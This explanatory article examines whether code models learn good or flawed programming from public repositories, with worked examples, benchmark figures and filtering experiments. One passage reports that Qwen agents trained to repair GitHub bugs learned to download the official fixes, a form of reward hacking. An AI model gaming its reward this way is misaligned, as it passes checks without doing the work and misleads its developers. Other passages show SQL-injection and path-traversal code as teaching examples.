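# Whether code models learn good programming from public repositories and commit histories, and where that learning fails

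## What code models are trained on, and what counts as good programming

A code model is a language model trained on source code, usually mixed with other text, that can write or edit programs. Most of the code comes from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where programmers store their projects and the history of changes to each one. Early code models mainly finished a line or a function while a programmer typed. Current ones also work as coding agents, which read through a project, run commands, change several files and check the result.

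Training on public code teaches a model to predict the code people wrote, which is not always the code its users want. Public repositories hold homework and abandoned experiments as well as carefully maintained libraries. Whether a model learns good programming from them also depends on what "good" means, since a program can do its job and still be dangerous to run or hard to maintain.

### A repository in miniature

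Suppose that a village library keeps track of its loans with a small Python program called `shelf`. The program's *repository* is the folder with all its files, plus the stored history of how they changed. One file contains this function:

```python
def fine(days_late: int, rate: int = 10) -> int:
    """Return the fine, in cents, for a book returned days_late days late."""
    return days_late * rate
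```

The first line is the *signature*, which gives the function's name, its parameters and, in this example, their types. The quoted sentence under it is the *docstring*, a description for human readers that has no effect on the result. Only the last line computes the result.

It computes the wrong thing for punctual readers. Someone who brings a book back three days early has a `days_late` of −3 and gets a fine of minus 30 cents. The librarian reports the problem on the project's page, and such a report is an *issue*. A volunteer, Mira, corrects the function and records her change as a *commit*, which stores the change with her name, the date and a short message ("No negative fines"). The *diff* of her commit lists the lines that it removes and adds:

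```diff
-    return days_late * rate
+    return max(days_late, 0) * rate
```

Mira does not have permission to change the library's copy, so she opens a *pull request*, a proposal that contains her commit, a description and a place for discussion. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, asks for a test. Mira adds one in a second commit, and the maintainer merges both. A copy of the file downloaded the next day contains the corrected line but no record of how it was corrected, and a copy downloaded a week earlier still contains the bug.

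### The stages of training

In *pre-training*, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next in the corpus. The formula has no term for whether the code works. Training therefore makes whichever line the corpus contains more probable after that docstring, whether it is the faulty line from the old version of `shelf` or the corrected line from the new one.

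Developers filter code before training on it, but mostly by its appearance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex, an early code model, by taking GPT models already trained on ordinary text and training them further on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. OpenAI first removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes similar filters for an open corpus of more than 900 billion tokens, with source code in 619 programming languages. Such filters check a file's surface features without running the code. For source files, Lozhkov and colleagues kept only the latest version of each repository's main branch. They collected pull requests separately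 and dropped those that nobody had approved or merged, so the selection of pull requests, at least, depended on people's judgment of the code.

*Mid-training* continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller and more selective corpus. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies the word to any phase between pre-training and the final tuning, while some developers call it continued pre-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed recipe from the chip maker Nvidia. About 41% of the tokens come from pull requests, with linked issues and review discussions where these exist, and 20% from whole repositories. Another 20% repeats pre-training data, to keep the model from losing what it has already learned, and 10% consists of recordings of coding agents at work. Commit histories, build logs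 and other long documents make up the rest.

In such a corpus, Mira's pull request would be one long document with the project's files first and her changes last, so that the model learns to predict a change from the situation that called for it. Training on documents this long requires a long context window. The Nvidia models took in about 8,000 tokens at a time during pre-training and 256,000 during mid-training. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, the smaller of the two models solved 64.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public Python projects, compared with 60.7% for the same model without mid-training. Both versions received identical instruction tuning before the test. Each comparison rests on a single run, and Singhal and colleagues caution that differences of one or two points may be noise. The difference here is 3.8 points, which is only modestly larger.

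*Instruction tuning*, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on demonstrations instead of documents. Each demonstration pairs a request with a good response. Training still uses a prediction loss, but someone has now chosen the responses. For the code model Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team had an agent act as the user, try out the proposed code and filter out responses that did not work (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). A judging model also ranked candidate responses by accuracy, usefulness and style. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as adding little raw ability and mainly shaping how the model responds.

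In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own programs and receives a score for each one. Training maximises the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

where $x$ is something the model wrote and $R(x)$ is its score. The output no longer has to resemble anything a person wrote. For code, the score often comes from *unit tests*, small programs that call a function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The Qwen Team generated such tests with other models and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most. Some of its tasks also asked for secure code or for the repair of a vulnerability. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, rewarded succinctness and conformance to engineering principles besides correctness, and added separate rewards for coding style.

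A model trained with rewards can learn any behavior that earns them, even if its designers did not intend it. When the Qwen Team trained agents to repair real bugs from GitHub projects, the agents learned to reconnect to GitHub and fetch the official fix. The team had to block commands that combined a repository link with a download tool.

### Three standards of good code

The most familiar standard is that the code does what was asked. A *functional test* checks this on a chosen ordinary input, such as whether `fine(3)` returns 30. The faulty version of `fine` also passes that test, because the test doesn't cover a book returned early. Researchers used to compare a generated program with a reference solution word by word, using scores such as BLEU, a machine-translation score. Chen and colleagues objected that very different programs can do the same job. They also found that wrong programs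 from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. Researchers now normally run the code instead, and SWE-bench extends this method to whole projects by counting a model's patch as correct if it passes the project's own tests.

Code should also resist attack. Suppose `shelf` has a second function that displays library notices by opening the file `"notices/" + name`. This works for `spring.txt`, but the name `../members.csv` points outside the notices folder, so the function displays the members' addresses. A *security test* runs the program on an input built to trigger one particular weakness, such as `../members.csv`. *Static analysis* searches the source code for known bad patterns without running it, for instance a file name from an untrusted user that is passed to `open` without a check. It can cover a lot of code with little effort, but it raises false alarms and misses some flaws.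 Flaws found by either method are usually labelled by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue in which this flaw, path traversal, is CWE-22. Some benchmarks run functional and security tests on the same program and count it as a success only if it passes both.

Good code must also suit the people who will read and change it later. Their needs are harder to test because they depend on the project and partly on taste. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition, for which maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote down what they would require before merging a change. A patch that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero, and the other requirements add to the score by weight. Unit tests check behaviour, while automatic checks limit which files a patch may change and how large it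 may be. The model's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test for negative fines that the faulty `fine` could pass would not detect the fault. A language model checks the diff against the maintainer's written criteria for readability and project conventions, so this part of the score depends on a model's judgement.

Such grading can catch flaws that don't show in a program's output. One FrontierCode task asks for a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that all of a program's warnings should pass through. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the rest of the message will still go to the error stream.

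Most published scores measure only the first of these standards. The Cursor Research Team criticizes coding evaluations in general for this, noting that developers also value quality and readability.

### Counting successes: pass@k and Codex

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to measure Codex. For each problem, the model writes a function body from a signature and a docstring, and an average of 7.7 unit tests check it. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published problems.

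A model can produce a different program each time it gets the same problem, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples passes all the tests. To estimate it, one draws a larger number $n$ of samples for each problem, counts the $c$ samples that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

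The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples in which every sample failed. If $c = 3$ of $n = 10$ samples pass, the estimate for $k = 1$ is $1 - 7/10 = 0.30$. For $k = 5$, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 21/252 \approx 0.92$. If all ten samples fail on a second problem, the estimate for that problem is 0, and pass@5 averaged over the two problems is about 0.46.

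Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate for $p$ in $1 - (1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. With an observed rate of 0.3 and $k = 5$, for example, the estimate is 0.83. Their own formula avoids this bias by averaging over all groups of $k$ samples from the $n$ generated for each problem. If each sample passes with probability $p$, any particular group fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected fraction of groups that fail entirely is also $(1-p)^k$. They used $n = 200$.

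The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. GPT-3, an earlier general language model, solved none. Chen and colleagues then trained Codex further on standalone functions known to be correct, from programming contests and projects with automatic tests. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, it produced at least one passing function for 77.5% of them.

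That last figure depends on using the unit tests to choose a correct sample, and a programmer who wants a new function often has no tests yet. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token instead solved 44.5% of the problems. Codex-S could therefore write a correct function for many problems, but its probabilities did not reliably identify which sample was correct. Codex also did worse on longer instructions. When docstrings chained simple text operations, each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. Some of its suggestions were also insecure, and HumanEval does not test for security.

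The best models now score above 95% on HumanEval, according to Codesota's *HumanEval, measured honestly*, so developers compare them on work in whole repositories instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks written from scratch, and 53.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of FrontierCode 1.1.

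## The argument that models copy the flaws of their training code

A common explanation for flaws in generated code is that the model learned them from its training data. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives a typical version: insecure patterns are common in public repositories, and once a model has absorbed them in pre-training, later training has trouble removing them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

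1. The training loss rewards a model for matching what the corpus contains.
2. The corpus contains much flawed code.
3. Nothing in the loss marks that code as flawed.

Therefore the model reproduces the flaws.

All three premises are roughly true of pre-training, but they don't quite establish the conclusion. A flawed way of doing a particular job can appear in many files and still be less common than a sound one. The model's input also includes the surrounding code, which often shows how careful its author was.

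### What the loss rewards

Suppose that `shelf` keeps its members in a database, and that a function looks up a member by name. Such databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a programmer can build the command in two ways:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = '" + name + "'")  # unsafe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = ?", (name,))      # safe
```

The first call pastes the name into the command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name makes the condition true for every member, so the database returns the whole list. This weakness is SQL injection, CWE-89. The second call sends the name separately, and the database treats it as a name whatever characters it contains. Both calls find the same member for an ordinary name, so a functional test is unlikely to distinguish them.

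Now suppose that 80% of the functions like this one in the corpus use the unsafe call and 20% use the safe one, and treat the choice between them as a single prediction. If the model gives the unsafe call a probability of $q$, its average loss on these functions is the cross-entropy

$$H(q) = -0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln (1-q)$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that predicts the corpus's own proportions has $q = 0.8$ and a loss of 0.50 nats. A model that gives the safe call 90% has $q = 0.1$ and a loss of 1.86 nats, nearly four times as much. No value does better than 0.8, because the derivative, $-0.8/q + 0.2/(1-q)$, is zero only there. If earlier training had taught the model to prefer the safe call, more training on this corpus would push it back toward 80/20.

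What the model writes also depends on how the surrounding software selects from the model's probabilities. Sampling at random according to those probabilities produces the unsafe call 80% of the time, as in the corpus, while always taking the likeliest option produces it every time. Many systems work between these extremes by sampling at a low *temperature* $T$, which means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.2$, which Chen and colleagues used in some of their Codex experiments, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1.

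The same arithmetic favours good code wherever good code is the majority. If 80% of the functions used the safe call, a model that always took the likeliest option would never write the unsafe one. The argument therefore holds only where the flawed way is the usual way of doing the job at hand, however much flawed code the corpus contains.

### How much of the corpus is flawed

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) searched for flawed code in The Stack v2, the open corpus that the StarCoder 2 developers assembled. Git, which most projects use to record changes, gives each version of a file a fingerprint computed from its contents. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the fingerprints from The Stack v2 in World of Code, a research collection with more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public repositories. A file in the corpus is out of date if a commit in any of those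 repositories replaced that version with a newer one.

The search has to cross repository boundaries because programmers copy files. The corpus contains only the latest version of each repository's main branch, but that version can include outdated copies of files from other repositories. Suppose another library copied the `shelf` file before Mira corrected it and never updated its copy. The latest version in that library's repository still charges negative fines, and the corpus includes it as current code.

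Jahanshahi and Mockus examined the full corpus of 583 million file versions and a cleaned subset of 87 million in 17 programming languages. They estimated most of their figures from a random sample of one in 128.

| | Full corpus | Cleaned subset |
|---|---|---|
| File versions that have a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of these that a bug fix replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files that nobody changed after creating them | 58% | 53% |

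Multiplying the first two rows suggests that about 3% of the full corpus, and 1.5% of the cleaned subset, consists of versions that someone later replaced with a bug fix. Most of these fixes were available by the time the corpus was created in 2024, since their median commit date was June 2020.

To find security flaws, Jahanshahi and Mockus searched for numbers from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which identifies individual vulnerabilities in particular products, whereas a CWE number identifies a type of weakness. In the cleaned subset, they found 19,944 file versions that were later replaced in a commit naming a CVE. These commits named 6,947 different CVEs. That is a lot of known vulnerabilities for a corpus that its developers had filtered and deduplicated, but the replaced versions are about one in 4,400 of the file versions in the subset.

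These counts depend on what programmers write in commit messages. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch", "error" or "problem". A commit called "Fix typo in the manual" would count, while Mira's "No negative fines" would not. When they checked 20 selected commits by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes, but 20 commits are too few to give a reliable error rate. A single message can also cover many files. In the sample from the full corpus, 845 commits naming a CVE replaced 20,765 file versions, about 25 each, and probably not all of those files contained the vulnerability. The method also misses vulnerabilities that programmers corrected without naming them and those that nobody has discovered yet. The figure of 6,947 could therefore be too high or too low.

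The large share of unchanged files is harder to interpret. Jahanshahi and Mockus argue that the first version of heavily used code is rarely free of errors, so a file that nobody changed probably saw little use. They acknowledge having no direct evidence for this. Some unchanged files are abandoned homework, and others are short functions that worked the first time.

Static analysis gives a second estimate of how much public code is flawed. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used the tool Semgrep to check 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack, and flagged 4.98% of them. More than half of the issues were departures from recommended practice, such as opening a file without specifying its character encoding. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or roughly 1% of all the functions, had a security issue. The most frequent of these included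 SQL injection, outdated cryptography and the unsafe loading of stored data. Such estimates depend on what the tool counts as a flaw. Improta and colleagues note that an earlier study flagged between 39% and 97% of Python functions, depending on the dataset, but it used a stricter tool that mostly reported problems with indentation and long lines.

Both audits also measure flaws across all kinds of code, but the argument depends on how common a flaw is among functions that do the same job. If only 1% of functions have a security issue, most functions probably do nothing that could create one. Among the few that look up a name in a database, the unsafe call could be rare or the usual choice, and an overall percentage doesn't show which.

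### Old bugs in new code

A more direct check is whether models reproduce particular old bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. They gave each of seven models the code before the faulty line, then compared the next line it wrote with both the faulty original and the correction. They scored textual similarity instead of testing the program because a single line can't run by itself.

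On average, a model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the correction, 149 that were closer to the bug, and 246 that resembled neither. Across all seven models, 415 of the 1,043 buggy lines, or 40%, matched the old bug exactly, although the average given in the paper's summary is 44%. The models differed a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug in 152 cases and the exact correction in 151, while only 18 of the 120 buggy lines from Google's much smaller Gemma-7B were exact copies.

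In one case, a program needs to trace the outlines of two shapes, `p1` and `p2`. The original programmer wrote `p1` in both places, and GPT-3.5 did the same. Guo and colleagues take such matches as a sign that the models had memorised the old files. That is plausible for bugs in well-known projects, whose old versions exist in many copies. However, the training data of the OpenAI models is not public, and repeating `p1` is an easy mistake. Where a programmer could easily make a mistake, that mistake may also be the most likely continuation for a model that has never seen the file.

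Guo and colleagues tested only places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the even split between bugs and corrections does not mean that half of what these models write is buggy. GPT-4 reproduced the exact correct line in 12% of these cases, compared with 30% for similar lines without a history of bugs. They also tried to reduce the errors by generating several completions and keeping the one most similar to the rest, but this made no significant difference. This method can't help where the old bug is the most probable line.

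### How the surrounding code changes the output

The third premise correctly describes the formula, which treats good and bad lines alike. But a model predicts each token from everything before it, and careful code tends to look different from careless code. Suppose a fifth of the files in the SQL example come from careful projects, which use the safe call 80% of the time. The rest come from careless projects, which use it 5% of the time. The overall share of safe calls is still 20%, since $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.2$.

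A model that can't distinguish careful projects from careless ones does best by giving the unsafe call a probability of 80% everywhere, with a loss of 0.50 nats. A model that can distinguish them has a loss of 0.50 nats in careful projects and 0.20 in careless ones, which averages 0.26 across the corpus. The loss therefore rewards a model for recognising signs of quality, even though it contains no term for quality. Such a model's most likely choice in a careful project is the safe call, but in a careless one it gives the unsafe call a probability of 95%, above the corpus average of 80%.

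Chen and colleagues tested Codex for this behaviour in 2021. They wrote solutions to 30 of the HumanEval problems with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three solved ones, and varied whether the three solutions were correct or buggy. Codex did worse after buggy solutions, and the difference was greater for larger models. Instructing Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped a little but did not eliminate the difference.

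Chen and colleagues think the result had little to do with the buggy examples being unusual, since GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs. In their view, Codex could have written better code but continued in the style of the prompt. The effect grew with model size, which fits this reading, because a larger model is better at predicting text, including the text that usually follows a buggy function. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, but this is weaker evidence, because examples show a model the expected form of an answer as well as a standard of quality.

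In a second test, Chen and colleagues looked for insecure code that appears without any bad code in the prompt. They used five prompts that asked for encryption keys or settings and generated about 30,000 samples from Codex models of different sizes. Two kinds of output counted as clearly insecure:

- keys of less than 2,048 bits for RSA, an encryption method whose keys are easier to break the shorter they are;
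- the ECB mode of AES, a method that encrypts data in blocks. In this mode identical blocks stay identical after encryption, which reveals patterns in the data.

The models frequently chose such settings, with no clear trend across a tenfold range of sizes. Larger models were better at writing functions that work. On HumanEval, a model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems on the first attempt, less than half as many as the largest Codex. The argument from copying predicts the security result if insecure settings were the usual ones in the training files, but the test examined only the models' output, so it can't show that they were.

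### The 2021 Copilot study

In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, a code completion tool that used a descendant of Codex. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of its security. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, each easy to complete in a way that introduced a particular weakness. Most of the weaknesses came from a public list of the 25 most dangerous types. They requested up to 25 suggestions from Copilot for each program and discarded those that did not compile even after small repairs. Of the 1,689 completed programs that remained, about 40% were vulnerable.

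The researchers checked the programs with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and by hand where CodeQL could not detect the weakness. They looked only for the weakness each scenario targeted and did not test whether the programs worked. The 40% rate therefore applies to scenarios chosen because they are prone to a flaw, which everyday programming tasks often are not. Current rates of insecure code come from other tests and later models.

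The rate depended heavily on the task. In the scenarios about path traversal, the weakness in `shelf`'s notices function, 60% of the suggestions were vulnerable, including the top-ranked suggestion in every scenario. For cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has inserted, 19% were vulnerable and every top-ranked suggestion was safe. When Pearce and colleagues asked for code to store passwords, Copilot often suggested MD5, a method of scrambling data that has long been considered insecure. A tool that followed the usual practice for each task would produce similarly uneven results. In NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans—bugs and all*, the study's principal investigator, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, was somewhat surprised by the 40% rate but pointed out that Copilot was trained only to produce text that would follow a given prompt, not to write good code.

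In another part of the study, Pearce and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the text around it. The task was to remove an email address from all subscriptions in an SQL database, and they made 16 changes to the prompt, one at a time. These are some of the results:

| Change to the prompt | Valid suggestions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 | 6 |
| A safe SQL function added above | 18 | 0 |
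| An unsafe SQL function added above | 18 | 17 |
| Author named as the developer of a popular library | 25 | 4 |
| Author named as Hammond Pearce | 24 | 11 |
| Words misspelled throughout the file | 23 | 13 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 25 | 10 |
| A note that an SQL injection flaw had been fixed | 25 | 12 |

The neighbouring function had by far the largest effect. A single safe example eliminated the vulnerable suggestions, while a single unsafe example made nearly all of them vulnerable. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance, since each row is based on one prompt and about 25 suggestions, but the results show no sign that asking for security helped. Pearce and colleagues had expected a note about a fix to make the suggestions safer, because such notes should accompany corrected code, but they found more vulnerable suggestions. Written instructions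 also had little effect in at least one later test. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that an explicit security instruction lowered the average vulnerability rate of five newer models only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

The Codex and Copilot experiments weaken the argument by showing that a model can write better code than the average of its corpus when the prompt contains a good example. But they also strengthen it by showing that flaws in a user's own project can spread through the model's suggestions. On this evidence, the programmers who would benefit most from safe suggestions are the least likely to get them, because their projects already contain unsafe SQL.

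### Training on filtered code

None of these experiments changed the training data. To show that flawed training code causes flawed output, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the flawed code and compare the results.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, did this on a small scale. They used the static analysis tool Bandit to check 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with descriptions. Bandit flagged 6,965, about 6%. They then trained one copy of the model CodeT5 on all the functions and another on only those Bandit hadn't flagged. They gave both copies five short descriptions of tasks that invite a security flaw, such as running a shell command or looking up a user in a database.

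For three of the five tasks, neither copy produced a function that worked or was complete enough to judge for security. The copy trained on all the functions answered the shell command task with code that repeated the same two-line check 54 times and never ran a command. Both copies safely solved the task of loading data from a file, so the only difference in security was in the database lookup. There, the copy trained on all the functions pasted the username into the SQL command, while the other used placeholders, as in the safe call above. Neither database answer would have run without corrections. Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times but got identical answers, so the repetition added no evidence.

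The paper's summary states that the filtered data led to fewer security issues. This is true, but it describes one answer to one prompt. The body of the paper more fairly calls the evidence weak. A difference of one answer could come from the filtering or from any small change to the training data.

Improta and colleagues ran a much stronger version of the experiment. They took two copies of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, and trained them further. They trained one on all 4.4 million functions from their audit, and the other on the same set after removing the 219,723 functions that Semgrep had flagged and another 37,253 with syntax errors. Each copy then wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions and signatures outside its further training data, and Semgrep checked the results.

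Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the copy trained on everything, and 2.16% of those from the copy trained on filtered data. With more than half a million functions on each side, chance can't explain the gap. Filtering did no measurable harm to correctness. On HumanEval, the copies solved 51% and 50% of the problems on the first attempt, a difference chance could easily explain. Before the further training, the model had solved 39%, and Semgrep had flagged 7.09% of its functions.

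The improvement was uneven. Improta and colleagues report the total number of issues and the share of each type, from which one can work out approximate counts:

| Type of issue | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Recommended practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |
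| All issues | 73,300 | 22,500 | −69% |

Security issues fell by a little less than half, although the filtered data contained no function that Semgrep would have flagged, so the remaining issues must have another source. One possible source is pre-training, since DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code. Improta and colleagues had no access to that corpus and could not count its flaws.

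Some flaws also seem to come from the model's own mistakes. Maintainability issues made up about a fifth of the issues in the training functions but nearly two thirds of those in the output of the copy trained on them. Most of the increase came from method calls without their parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing. Programmers rarely write either, so a model that reproduced its training code in proportion would rarely write them too. Yet filtering the training data cut maintainability issues by 71%, so the few examples in that data may have had more influence than their number suggests.

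The fall in warnings is also limited as evidence, because Semgrep both chose the functions to remove and graded the output. Two people checked 400 of its warnings by hand and, with a third settling disagreements, found 97.75% of them justified, so false alarms are not a serious problem. But flaws that Semgrep can't detect stayed in the training data and weren't counted in the results. Some flaws that it does detect matter little in context. Improta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a function that hashes the number of a vehicle listing. The first copy of the model used MD5, which Semgrep flags, and the second used the stronger SHA-256. If the function only needs a short label for each listing, MD5 may do no harm.

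Even with these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that flawed training code is one cause of flawed output. Improta and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which researchers did the opposite, adding vulnerable functions to small training sets of fewer than 700 examples. The more they added, the more often the models wrote vulnerable code.

Both filtering experiments changed only a late and comparatively small part of the training. They can't show how much safer a model would be if its developers filtered the whole pre-training corpus, or whether it would lose useful knowledge along with the flaws. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* recommends making security a main goal of pre-training by both filtering the data and changing the training objective. Developers can also try to change how a model writes code in later training.

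Chen and colleagues suggested a way to keep flawed code in the training data without teaching the model to produce it by default. Developers would label each training file by its quality, then attach the high-quality label to users' requests. In the SQL example, the label would make the safe call the most likely continuation, as the careful project did, even though most of the corpus still used the unsafe one. The loss would stay the same, but the labels would supply the mark of quality that is missing according to the third premise.

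## What models take from function names and signatures

Developers would have to add such quality labels, but they already label nearly every function with its purpose when they name it. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as carrying information through two channels. Structure, meaning the operations, their order and the flow of data between them, determines how a program behaves, while names and comments convey what its author meant it to do.

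If Mira replaced `days_late` with `var1` and `rate` with `var2` everywhere in `shelf`, the program would run the same way. Someone who saw only `return max(var1, 0) * var2` could still do the arithmetic, but would be unlikely to guess that it concerned late library books. Researchers can therefore change the names, keep the structure and measure how much worse a model does.

### Functions as labelled examples

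A function's signature and docstring come before its body, so a model that predicts the file in order has both in its input when it reaches the body. Predicting the body then means turning a description into code, much as in instruction tuning, where the description is a user's request. Millions of documented functions in public repositories thus serve as labelled examples of turning a request into code, although programmers wrote them for other reasons. This helps explain how Codex could complete functions from a signature and a docstring without instruction tuning.

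Functions without a docstring also help models learn, because names are related to the code they appear in. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) cites a system that predicted variable names with 62% accuracy, which would be impossible if programmers chose names at random.

These labels record what the author intended, which may differ from what the author wrote. The old version of `fine` had an accurate name and docstring above a faulty line. Such mismatches are presumably rare, so a model can predict well by relying on the name, and the loss barely penalizes it for not checking the code.

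### What a signature leaves out

Suppose that members of the village library can upload photos of book covers to `shelf`'s website. A programmer types the first two lines below, and a model might plausibly write the rest:

```python
def save_upload(file: BinaryIO, filename: str) -> str:
    """Save an uploaded file and return its path."""
    path = os.path.join("uploads", filename)
    with open(path, "wb") as out:
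        out.write(file.read())
    return path
```

Nearly every choice in the body follows from the signature, but the signature also leaves several questions open:

| Part | What a model can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `save_upload` | The function writes something to disk that came from outside the program | Which folder to use, and whether to overwrite an existing file |
| `file: BinaryIO` | `file.read()` will return bytes, so the copy needs the binary mode `"wb"` | How large the file is, and whether it is really a photo |
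| `filename: str` | This is the name for the saved copy | Who chose the name, and where it may point |
| `-> str` | The function returns text, probably the path | Whether the path should be relative or complete |

The dangerous open questions are about `filename`. A browser sends a file's name along with its contents, so a visitor can choose any name. If the visitor chooses `../shelf.py`, the function overwrites the library's own program. A name that starts with a slash is also dangerous, because `os.path.join` then drops the `"uploads"` part. This is path traversal, as in the notices function, except that the attacker can now write files as well as read them.

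Yet the same body is safe if the rest of the program makes up its own names, such as `cover-17.jpg`, and never passes on the visitor's. The type `str` covers both cases. The word "upload" hints that an outsider is involved, but it describes the file and leaves the origin of the name uncertain. A cautious programmer would replace the line that builds the path with a check:

```python
    folder = Path("uploads").resolve()
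    path = (folder / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise ValueError("outside the uploads folder")
```

Here `resolve` works out the real location, following any `..` steps, before the comparison. Both versions save `spring.jpg` correctly. To determine that the check is necessary, a model has to use the code that calls `save_upload` or treat file names as untrusted by default.

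Names can also affect whether a model detects such a flaw in existing code. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that renaming alone made most of the tested models worse at detecting vulnerabilities.

### Taking the names away

Le, Pham and colleagues renamed the classes, functions and variables in two collections of Python programs. ClassEval contains classes, which are bundles of data and functions, with long descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems, in which a typical variable name has about two characters. They used four kinds of renaming:

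- neutral placeholders such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`;
- look-alike strings of nearly identical characters;
- terms from an unrelated field, such as the medical `adrenaline_fd`;
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

In one experiment, four models summarised the programs, and GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference. These are the scores out of 100 for whole classes in ClassEval and for single functions in LiveCodeBench:

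| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. When the code had names like `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and described its rules. After the names were changed, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid, without mentioning a game.

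A model that reasons well may still write a worse summary after renaming, because a summary should explain what a program is for and renaming deletes much of the evidence about that. Contest solutions lose less of this evidence because a standard algorithm is recognisable from its structure. Models may also miss some of the evidence that remains. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports that random names lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's summary score by 15.2% when it received only the code's text, but by only 0.3% when it also received a graph of the code's structure.

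Predicting a program's output is a fairer test of reasoning, since names do not affect the correct answer. Le, Pham and colleagues still found that renaming lowered the share of correct first predictions from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. They do not say which model produced these figures.

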